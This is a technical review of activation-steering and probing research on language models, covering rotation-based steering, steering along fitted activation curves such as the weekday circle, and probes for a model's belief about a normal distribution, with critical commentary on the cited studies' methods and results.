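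Write $h_P$ for the part of $h$ that lies in the plane. Steering to a target angle $\theta$, now measured from $b_1$ within the plane, gives

$$h' = h - h_P + \|h_P\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2).$$

The formula rotates the part of each activation that lies in the plane to the same angle and leaves the rest unchanged. The two parts are at right angles and both keep their length, so by Pythagoras the whole activation does too. *Selective Steering* (2026) claims that the formula fails to preserve length, but its proof shows only that a target angle of 0° changes the activation, which is expected unless the activation was already at that angle.

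Rotation moves an activation by at most $2\|h_P\|$, where $h_P$ is the activation's component in the rotation plane, whereas adding a steering vector can move it any distance. For example, if an activation has length 10 and its component in the plane has length 2, rotation moves it by at most 4, whatever the angle. An adaptive variant of rotation changes only activations with a positive projection onto $b_1$.

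Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive variant on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in 10° steps around the circle. The behaviour changed gradually and then changed back, and the effect was weakest in Gemma 2 9B. When they chose both axes at random, the method had little effect on five of the six models. The method also steered emotion. A happiness score for the generated text was low at 0°, rose until about 140° and fell again between 290° and 310°.

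They measured fluency by computing the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They compared their fixed plane with the plane that contains the activation and $b_1$, where ordinary addition takes place.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane: mean (highest) | Plane through the activation: mean (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 2.9 (4.0) | 5.6 (56.7) |
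| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.2 | 3.2 (6.0) | 3.6 (13.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

The fixed plane avoids the large spikes, probably partly because it moves activations less. The other plane contains the whole activation, so all of it can rotate. The mean perplexities are harder to interpret because repetitive text also has low perplexity. The non-adaptive version produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles in both 3-billion-parameter models, while the larger models stayed coherent at all angles.

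Accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each stayed close to the unsteered level at all rotation angles for every model except Qwen2.5 3B, which lost accuracy between 160° and 280°. With so few questions, a loss of a point or two would be hard to detect.

Rotation did barely better than addition on the target behaviour. Vu and Nguyen ran both in the plane through the activation, and the scores differed by at most two percentage points on three measures across all six models. In practice, rotation is easier to tune, because a single angle replaces a separate, unbounded strength for each layer.

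Angular Steering may suit some behaviours better than others. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that it changed sycophancy by an average of only 2.2 percentage points, and attributes this to every activation ending at the same angle whatever the input. However, that test used steering at one layer, while Vu and Nguyen steered at every normalisation step.

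### Spherical Steering

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, use the great-circle formula directly. They rotate each activation towards the normalised difference of means between correct and incorrect answers. A gate chooses $t$ separately for each token from the cosine $s$ between the activation and $\hat d$:

$$\delta = -\tanh(\kappa s), \qquad t = \begin{cases} t_{\max}\,\dfrac{\delta-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } \delta > \tau\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

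The score $\delta$ is close to 1 when the activation points away from the target and close to −1 when it points towards it. The threshold $\tau$ determines which tokens to rotate, $t_{\max}$ limits how far, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the gate responds.

In practice the gate is close to an on/off switch. With the $\kappa = 20$ that You et al. suggest, $\tau = 0.3$ and $t_{\max} = 0.8$, an activation at 91.1° to the target ($s=-0.02$) rotates 9% of the way, one at 92.9° rotates 53%, and one at 95.7° rotates 76%. Activations at less than a right angle to the target don't move.

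Their main test was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For free-form answers, they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, as scored by two judge models.

| Model | Method | Multiple choice, average (%) | Truthful × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Unsteered | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| | Addition | 40.5 | 49.7 |
| | Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 |
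| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Unsteered | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| | Addition | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| | Spherical Steering | 51.6 | 77.8 |

On Llama, the method also beat addition by 11 points on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and by 10 on StoryCloze, a test of choosing the better ending to a short story. On MMLU, WinoGrande and BoolQ, it led by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

The trade-off between effect and damage remains even when the length is fixed. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, raising $t_{\max}$ from 0.4 to 1 increased the share of truthful answers from 49% to 97%, but the share of informative ones fell from 97% to 12%. The prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, so it could easily be truthful without being informative.

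### Whether rotation or the gate does the work

The table compares gated rotation with ungated addition, so its results don't separate the effect of rotation from that of the gate. You et al. also ran both methods without a gate, matching them by how much each reduced the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations spread over. Rotation was 8–10 points more accurate on multiple choice. They give the gate threshold for this test as 0.999, which would close the gate almost completely, so it is probably a misprint for −0.999. The gate also helped in Qwen2.5 7B, where ungated rotation sharply damaged free-form answers once $t$ exceeded 0.6, while gated rotation stayed stable up to $t_{\max}=1$.

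Other groups have had mixed results. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), on safety steering across several categories of harm, found that rotation defended better than a matched additive update. *GGSS* (2026), which steers vision-language models away from social bias, compared rotation and addition using the same gate. The difference was within sampling noise in the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models. In Pixtral 12B, rotation was significantly better, and addition also lowered the score on a general benchmark by 6.3 points. The paper concludes that geometry becomes decisive with scale, but a single 12-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for a trend.

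The gate can also make it hard to compare rotation with addition. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the gate stayed mostly closed for sentiment in a Llama and a Qwen model, so even the largest rotation often had too little effect for a comparison. That study did not test ungated rotation.

### Angle and length as separate settings

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the assumptions behind rotation in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, at a layer three-quarters of the way through each. At the last prompt token, the standard deviation of activation length was 6–9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma 2 9B. So natural activations lie near a common sphere in some models and not in others. Rotation doesn't strictly need a common sphere, since it preserves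 the length of each activation.

They then trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, for example 92.4% against 92.5% on film-review sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Classifiers given only its length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance, so length carries almost no information about these concepts.

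It does affect whether the model can still write. Aparin and Gaintseva steered each token to a chosen cosine $\gamma$ with the target direction and multiplied its length by a factor $\beta$:

$$h' = \beta\,\|h\|\left(\gamma\,\hat d + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;\hat v\right),$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction of the activation's other content. Plain rotation is the case $\beta=1$. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

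| Target cosine $\gamma$ | Behaviour gain at $\beta=1$ (points) | Perplexity ratio, $\beta=1$ | Perplexity ratio, $\beta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.6 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | +6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | +3.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Lengthening the activation by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 at the strongest setting and changed the behaviour scores by less than 1.5 points at every setting. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that steering needs two parameters, an angle for the behaviour and a length for stability, whereas addition has a single strength that changes both. I think the factor of 1.8 overstates the practical gain, because length hardly matters at $\gamma=0.3$, which already gives most of the behaviour gain, and text with 84 times the normal perplexity is useless anyway.

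The same experiments are evidence against strictly preserving an activation's length. Aparin and Gaintseva chose the strength of addition separately for each token so that it reached the same $\gamma$ as rotation. The two methods then produced activations that differed only in length. If an activation starts at right angles to the target, addition lengthens it by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is 1.05 at $\gamma=0.3$ and 1.40 at $\gamma=0.7$. At high $\gamma$, addition had much lower perplexity than rotation and kept more of the model's MMLU accuracy.

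Aparin and Gaintseva's explanation is that a longer activation has more room for information besides the steered concept. Another possible explanation is that RMSNorm makes a block's update independent of the length of its input. Later updates are then smaller relative to a longer activation, which would weaken the later layers' response to an unusual direction. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

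### The right length in the wrong place

An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so activations of a fixed length lie on a 4,095-dimensional sphere. If natural activations lie near a low-dimensional set, almost all of that sphere has no natural activations on it.

Two activations can have the same length and the same angle to the target direction but lead to different perplexity. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by taking rotated activations and turning the direction of their remaining content, $\hat v$, by 0.2 radians (11°) towards an unrelated direction. The length and the cosine with the target stayed the same, but perplexity rose by 22–23%. It rose by 32–43% when they turned $\hat v$ towards directions in which activations vary most, and by 15–21% for random directions, though each of these ranges comes from only two cases.

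The weekday circle shows the problem more clearly. Suppose the circle has radius $r$ and its centre is $3r$ from the origin, at right angles to the plane of the circle. All seven days then have the same length, $3.16r$. Rotating halfway from Monday to Thursday keeps that length, but the great circle runs around the origin, not around the centre of the weekday circle. The result is $0.81r$ from the nearest weekday, no closer than the midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday. The halfway point along the weekday circle itself is only $0.45r$ from the nearest weekday, but following that circle requires fitting a curve to the activations.

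## Steering along the circle of weekdays and other fitted curves

Researchers found such curves before anyone compared them with the model's outputs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that no single direction can represent, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to count forward through the days and months. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark intervened similarly on numbers, which they found on a helix. Wurgaft and colleagues added a second curve, through the model's output probabilities, and tested whether moving along the activation curve moves the outputs along the output curve.

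### Two fitted curves

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of counting question. The weekday task has 49 prompts, one for each combination of a starting day and a step of one to seven days ("What day is four days after Monday?"). The month task has 84 prompts, the letter task 48 and the age task 909. Days and months repeat in a cycle, while letters and ages run in a line. The procedure for each task was:

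1. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, at layer 28 of 32. They chose a late layer so that the model would already have formed the full geometry of the concept.
2. They reduced each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64 by keeping its components along the 64 directions in which the recorded activations vary most.
3. They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the Wednesday centroid.
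4. They fitted a cubic spline through the centroids. This is a chain of cubic polynomials that passes through every centroid without kinks. For days and months, the chain closes into a loop.

The spline $s(u)$ maps each coordinate $u$ to an activation. For letters and ages, the experimenters set $u$ to the item's place in the sequence. For days and months, $u$ is the centroid's angle in the plane of the two largest components.

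The output curve starts from the model's next-token probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues added up the spellings of each answer ("Monday", "monday" and so on) and put all remaining tokens into one "other" entry, which leaves eight probabilities for the weekday task. They averaged these over the prompts with the same correct answer, then took the square root of each average. Because probabilities sum to 1, the squares of these roots also sum to 1, so every output lies on a sphere of radius 1. This is Hellinger space, and the distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$ in it is

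$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\big\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\big\|.$$

The distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no answer in common. It is 0.54 between certainty about Monday and an even split between Monday and Tuesday. The second spline runs through the averaged outputs and stays on the sphere, so every point on it is a valid set of probabilities.

Distances along the two curves were close to proportional, so Wurgaft and colleagues call the curves approximately isometric. The correlation between the distances was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. When they used straight-line distances between the activations instead, the correlations with distance along the output curve fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

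These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. If 24 points were scattered at random in a 64-dimensional space and joined in alphabetical order, the path would grow by about the same amount with each letter, because random points in so many dimensions are all about equally far apart. A second random set, joined in the same order, would give almost exactly proportional path lengths, while the straight-line distances would again correlate poorly. The figures for letters and ages therefore partly reflect the order in which the experimenters joined the points. Gupta and colleagues provide better evidence that the activations themselves follow the calendar. They looked for the shortest closed route through the seven weekday centroids, and of the 360 possible routes, the shortest visited the days in calendar order every time they fitted the loop.

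### Fifty points between two answers

To steer from one answer to another, say from Monday to Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight-line interpolation between the two centroids with a curved path that interpolates between the centroids' coordinates on the spline, $u_0$ and $u_1$:

$$\pi_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

They took 50 evenly spaced points on each path. For each point, they replaced the activation at the last token with that point, ran the remaining layers and recorded the output. They repeated this on 16 prompts drawn at random from the task and averaged the results. They covered all 42 ordered pairs of days for the weekday task and 50 random pairs for the other tasks.

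Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curved path, but jumped between non-neighbouring answers along the straight path, a behaviour Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the unrelated tokens grouped under "other" had more total probability than any single answer.

To measure how natural a path's outputs are, they computed an energy score. At each waypoint they found the point on the output curve closest to the model's output, measured the distance and added up the 50 distances:

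$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{50}\;\min_{q}\Big[-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_{k,i}\,q_i}\Big]$$

Here $p_k$ is the output at waypoint $k$, and $q$ ranges over the output curve. The inner sum is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share no answer. Low energy means the outputs stay close to the curve. Dividing the energy by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives the typical overlap at a single waypoint, which is easier to interpret.

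| Task | Energy, curved | Energy, straight | Typical overlap, curved | Typical overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99% | 98% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99% | 98% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95% | 87% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90% | 76% |

The curved path had lower energy in every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average (p < 0.001). For weekdays and months, though, both paths stayed very close to the output curve most of the time. The gap was large only for letters and ages, where even the curved path strayed noticeably.

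### Why the straight path jumps

Wurgaft and colleagues interpret the jumps as a sign that the straight line cuts through regions where the model's activations never fall. But jumps would appear even if the later layers handled unfamiliar activations well. Only a few layers remain after layer 28. If together they act as one linear map from the activation to the logits, a straight path through activations gives a straight path through logits, and halfway along it each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends.

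For example, suppose that a natural output gives 90% to the right day, 3% to each neighbouring day, 0.5% to each of the other four days and 2% to all other tokens. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the linear map gives:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Monday, Thursday | 32% each |
| Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday | 6% each |
| Saturday | 2% |
| All other tokens | 10% |

On the straight path, Tuesday and Wednesday are never the most likely tokens because neither endpoint gives them much probability. The unrelated tokens rise from 2% to 10% because the two endpoints give them similar probabilities but give the days different ones. Both the jump and the rise in unrelated tokens therefore follow from the last step of the computation. The weekday jumps are consistent with the off-manifold account of steering failures, but that account isn't needed to explain them.

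The halfway output in this example is 0.29 away from the natural Monday output, so a little over three such waypoints out of 50 would produce the straight weekday paths' average energy of 0.93. The energy score doesn't penalise skipping days. A path that switched from the Monday output to the Thursday output in a single step would have an energy of zero, because every output along it would be natural. Oozeer and colleagues reused the four tasks. To catch skipped answers, they also measured how many of the answers in between became the model's top prediction at some waypoint.

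An even split between Monday and Thursday is the right output for some prompts, such as one that says a flight leaves on either Monday or Thursday. It scores as unnatural here because the output curve comes from 49 prompts with one correct answer each, plus interpolation between their averages. An even split between Monday and Tuesday can score as natural even if none of the 49 prompts produces one.

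### The same endpoints, but an unusual baseline

Both paths begin and end at the same centroids, so the curve's advantage comes entirely from what lies between them. Every answer in the four language tasks has its own centroid, and the curve adds only the points between answers. An experimenter who wants the model to answer "Wednesday" can therefore use the Wednesday centroid directly.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe their straight path as the standard additive baseline, but they replaced the prompt's activation rather than adding a vector to it. Replacement erases whatever else the prompt had put there. They also intervened at only one token, shortly before the output, and measured only the next token. The experiment therefore can't show common failures of ordinary steering, such as inputs that move the wrong way, text that degrades over many tokens or changes in untargeted behaviours.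 In their discussion, they nevertheless attribute brittleness, incoherence and off-target effects to the mismatch between flat steering and curved representations. They leave refusal, sycophancy, persuasion and longer outputs to future work. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from the company behind much of the research, says that straight-line steering succeeds when the concept lies on a straight line.

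The two methods also differ in how much of the activation they replace. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation on the straight path, but only its 64 fitted components on the curved path. Keeping the rest of the prompt's activation could have made the curved outputs look more natural for reasons unrelated to the curve, but this probably explains little of the difference in energy. The 49 weekday prompts can differ from one another in at most 48 directions, and the 48 letter prompts in at most 47, so 64 components fitted to those prompts would capture every difference among them. The two replacements would then be equivalent for these two tasks, yet the energy ratios, 2.7 and 2.9, are about the same as for months (3.0) and ages (2.6). Oozeer and colleagues avoided the problem by confining both methods to the 64 components. They also learned a path from the model's outputs that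 had lower energy than either method on weekdays and months, although it replaced the whole activation.

The spline has practical limits too. Oozeer and colleagues point out that someone must label the activations to compute the centroids, put the centroids in order and decide whether the curve closes into a loop. These requirements are easy to meet for weekdays, but it is unclear what the ordered values of sycophancy would be. The method also gives no path for an activation that isn't on the curve. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a useful low-dimensional approximation to the activations exists, not that the model really contains a smooth activation manifold.

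### Searching from the outputs back to the activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 points along the output curve between two answers and searched for activations that make the model produce those outputs. If the activation curve reflects something real about the model, the search should find a path close to it without using the curve's location.

The search started from the straight line between the two centroids and adjusted a path with ten control points to minimize the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets. The score for the resulting path was $R^2$, which is 1 if every point on the path lies on the activation curve.

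| Task | $R^2$ of the path found | $R^2$ of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The test is fairly demanding because the search started from the straight line and had to bend the path by itself, but other choices made it easier to pass. The search could change only the first 32 of the 64 components, and those components came from natural activations on the same task, so the path could not move far from natural activations. Wurgaft and colleagues also projected both paths onto the directions in which the activation curve extends before computing $R^2$, so departures in other directions do not affect the score.

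The searches on months, letters and ages included a small penalty on activations whose length differs from what the straight line between the centroids would suggest. The experimenters explain that this discourages the search from drifting into a "high-norm shortcut basin", where much longer activations also produce the right outputs. If such shortcuts exist, natural outputs do not guarantee natural activations. The search recovered the curve partly because the penalty steered it away from other solutions, though the weekday search still reached 0.77 without it.

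### Grids, a cylinder and a car on a hill

The weekday circle could just reflect which words appear near each other in training text. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a geometry that the model could learn only from its prompt. They assigned ordinary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the nodes of a 5×5 grid and prompted Llama 3.1 8B with a random walk of 2,048 nouns, each next to the previous one on the grid. Earlier work had shown that a model's activations gradually rearrange to match the grid during such a walk. The researchers fitted a two-dimensional sheet through the average activation for each grid position, using the true grid coordinates.

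Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the model's predictions mostly horizontally across the grid, and moving along the other shifted them mostly vertically. Straight paths again made the predictions jump. Distances along the activation sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the matching output sheet, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For a 9×9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. This is good evidence that the geometry doesn't depend on word statistics in the training data, although the experimenters again supplied the coordinates.

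The last test used a world model, a network that predicts the next video frame from the current frame and an action. Wurgaft and colleagues trained one on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and fitted a curve to the network's activations as a function of the car's position. Because position is continuous, points between two centroids have a clear meaning, unlike points between two weekdays. When they steered from a position near the valley floor to one near the goal in 20 steps, the curved path produced frames of the car moving smoothly up the hill. The straight path produced frames that were blurred or left the car's position ambiguous, followed by a jump to the end.

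The predicted frames are more convincing evidence than the numbers. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.996, against 0.06 for straight-line distances, and the reverse search ended on average 0.29 from the activation curve, while the straight line was 2.22 away. But the "output" in these figures is a set of probabilities over positions, not the predicted frame, and the researchers computed those probabilities from the distances between the activation and points on the fitted activation curve. An activation therefore has a natural output roughly when it lies near the curve, so the agreement between the two largely follows from how the output was computed.

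### A ring or seven separate states

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the arcs between weekdays mean anything to the model. They fitted the same kind of loop in Llama 3.1 8B, but at layer 2 and at the weekday token itself, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They also added an offset instead of replacing the activation:

$$x = h + s(u) - \mu_d,$$

where $h$ is the prompt's own activation and $\mu_d$ is the centroid of the day it mentions. This keeps whatever else the activation holds.

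As they moved round the loop at constant speed, the output at the end of the sentence changed in steps, staying almost constant near each day and changing rapidly in between. At layer 28 the change was smoother. Both results also held with Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts, with steps at the weekday token in layer 2 and a smooth change at the last token in layer 28. Wurgaft and colleagues' finding therefore replicates, but only where they tested for it.

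Where the intervention happens explains much of the difference. Gupta and colleagues found that steering at the weekday token succeeded about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working entirely by layer 22. Steering at the last token never worked before layer 18 and reached 83% by layer 31. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore steered along a loop of answers that the model had almost finished producing, so it is less surprising that the shape of these activations matches the shape of the outputs. Steering early leaves many more layers to amplify some differences and suppress others.

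The loop may also matter less to the computation than its neat shape suggests. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. The features that do the adding repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal addition, rather than every 12. This complicates the conclusion of Engels and colleagues that models use the circles for this kind of sum, although the two studies used different versions of Llama.

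Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect the activations at layer 28. For small moves along the loop, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive on the arcs between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, respectively. Earlier studies had found that natural activations tend to lie where models are least sensitive, so the pattern suggests seven natural states with unnatural gaps between them. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody has established how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations.

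They then looked for something the arcs might encode. Engels and colleagues had suggested the time of day, so that late on Monday would lie partway to Tuesday. In prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}", the time did shift the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than two minutes. A move of the same length along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, with the component along the loop removed, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

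Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the arcs either. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the circle as the two days became equally likely. At an even split, their average radius was 21–27% smaller than for a definite day. For days two or three apart, the activations stayed in two clusters, each in line with one of the days. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close to separate. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty moved activations off the original loop instead of along it, in an experiment on Llama 3.1 70B. They made the weekday questions harder by increasing the number of days to add, and the model's growing uncertainty produced a separate circle for each level of difficulty, stacked into a curved cylinder.

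This weakens the idea that a point between two weekdays on the curve is a natural in-between state. A model that splits its probability between Monday and Wednesday should not favour Tuesday, but Tuesday lies between them on the loop.

Steering with a fixed curve faces a different problem in ordinary text, where context shifts the activations. In about 33,000 web excerpts that ended in a weekday, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 loop radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Gupta and colleagues then swapped the final weekday in each excerpt for the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the scatter had therefore come from the context, which shifts all seven days together without rotating them. As a result, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday on a loop fitted to one set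 of prompts may coincide, at least within the plane of the loop, with a day in another context. Adding an offset along the loop adjusts to such shifts, but replacing the activation with a point on a fixed loop does not.

Even if the model has only seven weekday states, the curved path from Monday to Thursday still has the advantage of passing through Tuesday and Wednesday, which are states the model uses, while the straight line passes through no weekday states in between. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, and that a continuous property such as colour might fill the space between its labelled points.

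## Probing and steering a model's belief about a normal distribution

The mean of a list of numbers is continuous, so a mean of 525 is as meaningful as a mean of 500, whereas a point between Monday and Tuesday may mean nothing. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), also from Goodfire, used such lists to study curved activations where they knew the right answer. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers and examined how it represents the mean and spread of the distribution the numbers were drawn from.

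### Reading the belief off the next token

Each prompt is a comma-separated list such as "533,460,689,432", drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation, or spread, $\sigma$. The experimenters rounded the numbers and clipped them to the range 0–999. Llama 3.2 has a single token for each of these 1,000 numbers, so its next-token probabilities after a comma cover every possible next number at once. If $p_n$ is the probability of the number $n$, the implied mean and spread are

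$$m = \sum_{n=0}^{999} n\,p_n, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sum_{n=0}^{999} (n-m)^2\,p_n}.$$

The model's "belief" is this distribution and nothing more. Nobody asks the model what the mean is.

Early in the list, the probabilities are close to uniform, which corresponds to a spread of about 289. After about 100 numbers, they closely match the true distribution. A sample of 100 numbers with a spread of 100 is too small to form a smooth bell curve, so Sarfati and colleagues infer that the model is biased towards normal distributions.

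They then collected activations at the commas for nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the spread fixed at 100. They also varied the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Each set of activations lies near a smooth, strongly curved line, and the two lines are roughly at right angles. They saw qualitatively similar curves in other Llama models and in the LFM and OLMo families.

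### Why one probe misreads a curve

A linear probe is a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, chosen so that $w\cdot x + b$ predicts some property of the activation $x$. It measures the position of $x$ along $w$, so its output doesn't change when $x$ moves at right angles to $w$. The most informative direction changes from point to point on a curved family of activations.

Suppose the nine means are evenly spaced along a half circle of radius 1, with 300 at one end and 700 at the other. One probe uses the direction from 300 to 350, and another uses the direction from 300 to 700.

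| Mean | Position along the 300→350 direction | Position along the 300→700 direction |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 350 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| 400 | 0.56 | −0.71 |
| 450 | 0.83 | −0.38 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 550 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 600 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 650 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 700 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The local probe separates 300 from 350 well but gives 350 and 700 the same reading. The global probe puts all nine means in the right order but places those near each end too close together. Its reading changes by only 0.08 between 300 and 350, compared with 0.38 between 450 and 500, so the same amount of noise causes many more errors near the ends. If the means lay on a full circle, no single direction would put them in the right order.

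Curvature doesn't always cause this problem. Sarfati and colleagues give the example of a helicoid, a surface shaped like a spiral ramp. If a property changes steadily along one straight axis of the ramp, a single probe can read it however much the surface twists. The shape of the activations doesn't determine how many directions a probe needs.

### Field probes

In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) replaced the single probe with a linear field probe, a family of probes with one weight vector for each value of the property. They proved that the geometry of the family determines which functions of the property a linear readout can compute.

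Sarfati and colleagues built such a family by training a classifier with nine outputs at every layer:

$$P(\mu_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_i\cdot x}}{\sum_{j} e^{w_j\cdot x}}$$

They trained it on 80% of the activations and tested it on the rest. It identified the right mean 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last, where guessing would give 11%. But accuracy alone doesn't show that the probes form a coherent family, since a classifier can separate nine unrelated categories equally well. Sarfati and colleagues offer three further findings:

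- The directions of the probes change smoothly as the mean changes.
- A probe for 350 that they constructed from the probes for 300 and 400 resembled the one they had trained on 350.
- A probe that they trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well on 350 and 400, and worse still on pairs farther away.

They interpret the last result as a sign of curvature, but the drop is evidence of curvature only if each new pair gets its own boundary between the two classes. A boundary between 300 and 350 leaves 400 and 450 on the same side, so a probe that keeps it would score 50% on that pair even if the activations lay on a straight line. It would also be fairer to compare the field probe with the best single direction for the whole range, which in the half-circle example at least keeps the means in order.

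The second finding is the least certain. In *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, a researcher reran the study on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Most of the results replicated, but the constructed probes resembled the trained ones much less than Sarfati and colleagues had reported. This was still true when the researcher ran the original code.

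Sarfati and colleagues found that the number of directions the probes use rises through the layers and drops at the last one. In the rerun, the researcher trained the same probes with a different optimiser, and the number was low at every layer, with no drop at the end. The shape of a probe family therefore depends partly on how the experimenter fits it.

### Other probes for curved variables

For a property that repeats in a cycle, an experimenter can keep ordinary linear probes and change what they predict. One probe predicts the cosine of the position in the cycle and another predicts the sine. For a cycle of length $T$ and position $k$,

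$$w_c\cdot x + b_c \approx \cos\frac{2\pi k}{T}, \qquad w_s\cdot x + b_s \approx \sin\frac{2\pi k}{T},$$

and the two readings together give an angle, and so $k$. Feucht and colleagues use a version that Engels and colleagues suggested. It first reduces the activations to the five directions of greatest variation and then fits the probes by least squares, which works particularly well with small datasets.

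The sine and cosine are a guess about which functions of the property are linear in the activations. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, learns the functions from data instead. For activations $x_i$ with known values $z_i$, such as the release years of songs, his method looks for the function $f$ and the probe that agree best:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\;\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\big)^2$$

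Each function must have mean zero and variance one, which rules out the trivial solution $f=0$. Penalties discourage large weights and wiggly functions. The method then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, Modell regresses the activations on the functions, which gives a curve $\phi(z)$ through activation space.

He applied this to the last-token activations of Llama 2 7B on the names of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, keeping half for testing. The first function was almost exactly the release year, so an ordinary probe for the year did about as well at every layer. The other functions added information that a single direction can't provide. One direction can order songs by year, but a detector for the 1970s must rise and then fall with the year, because that decade is in the middle of the range. Five functions together roughly separated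 the decades. In the same experiment on 17,381 places in the United States, the best function was easier to predict than latitude or longitude, and many of the others picked out individual states.

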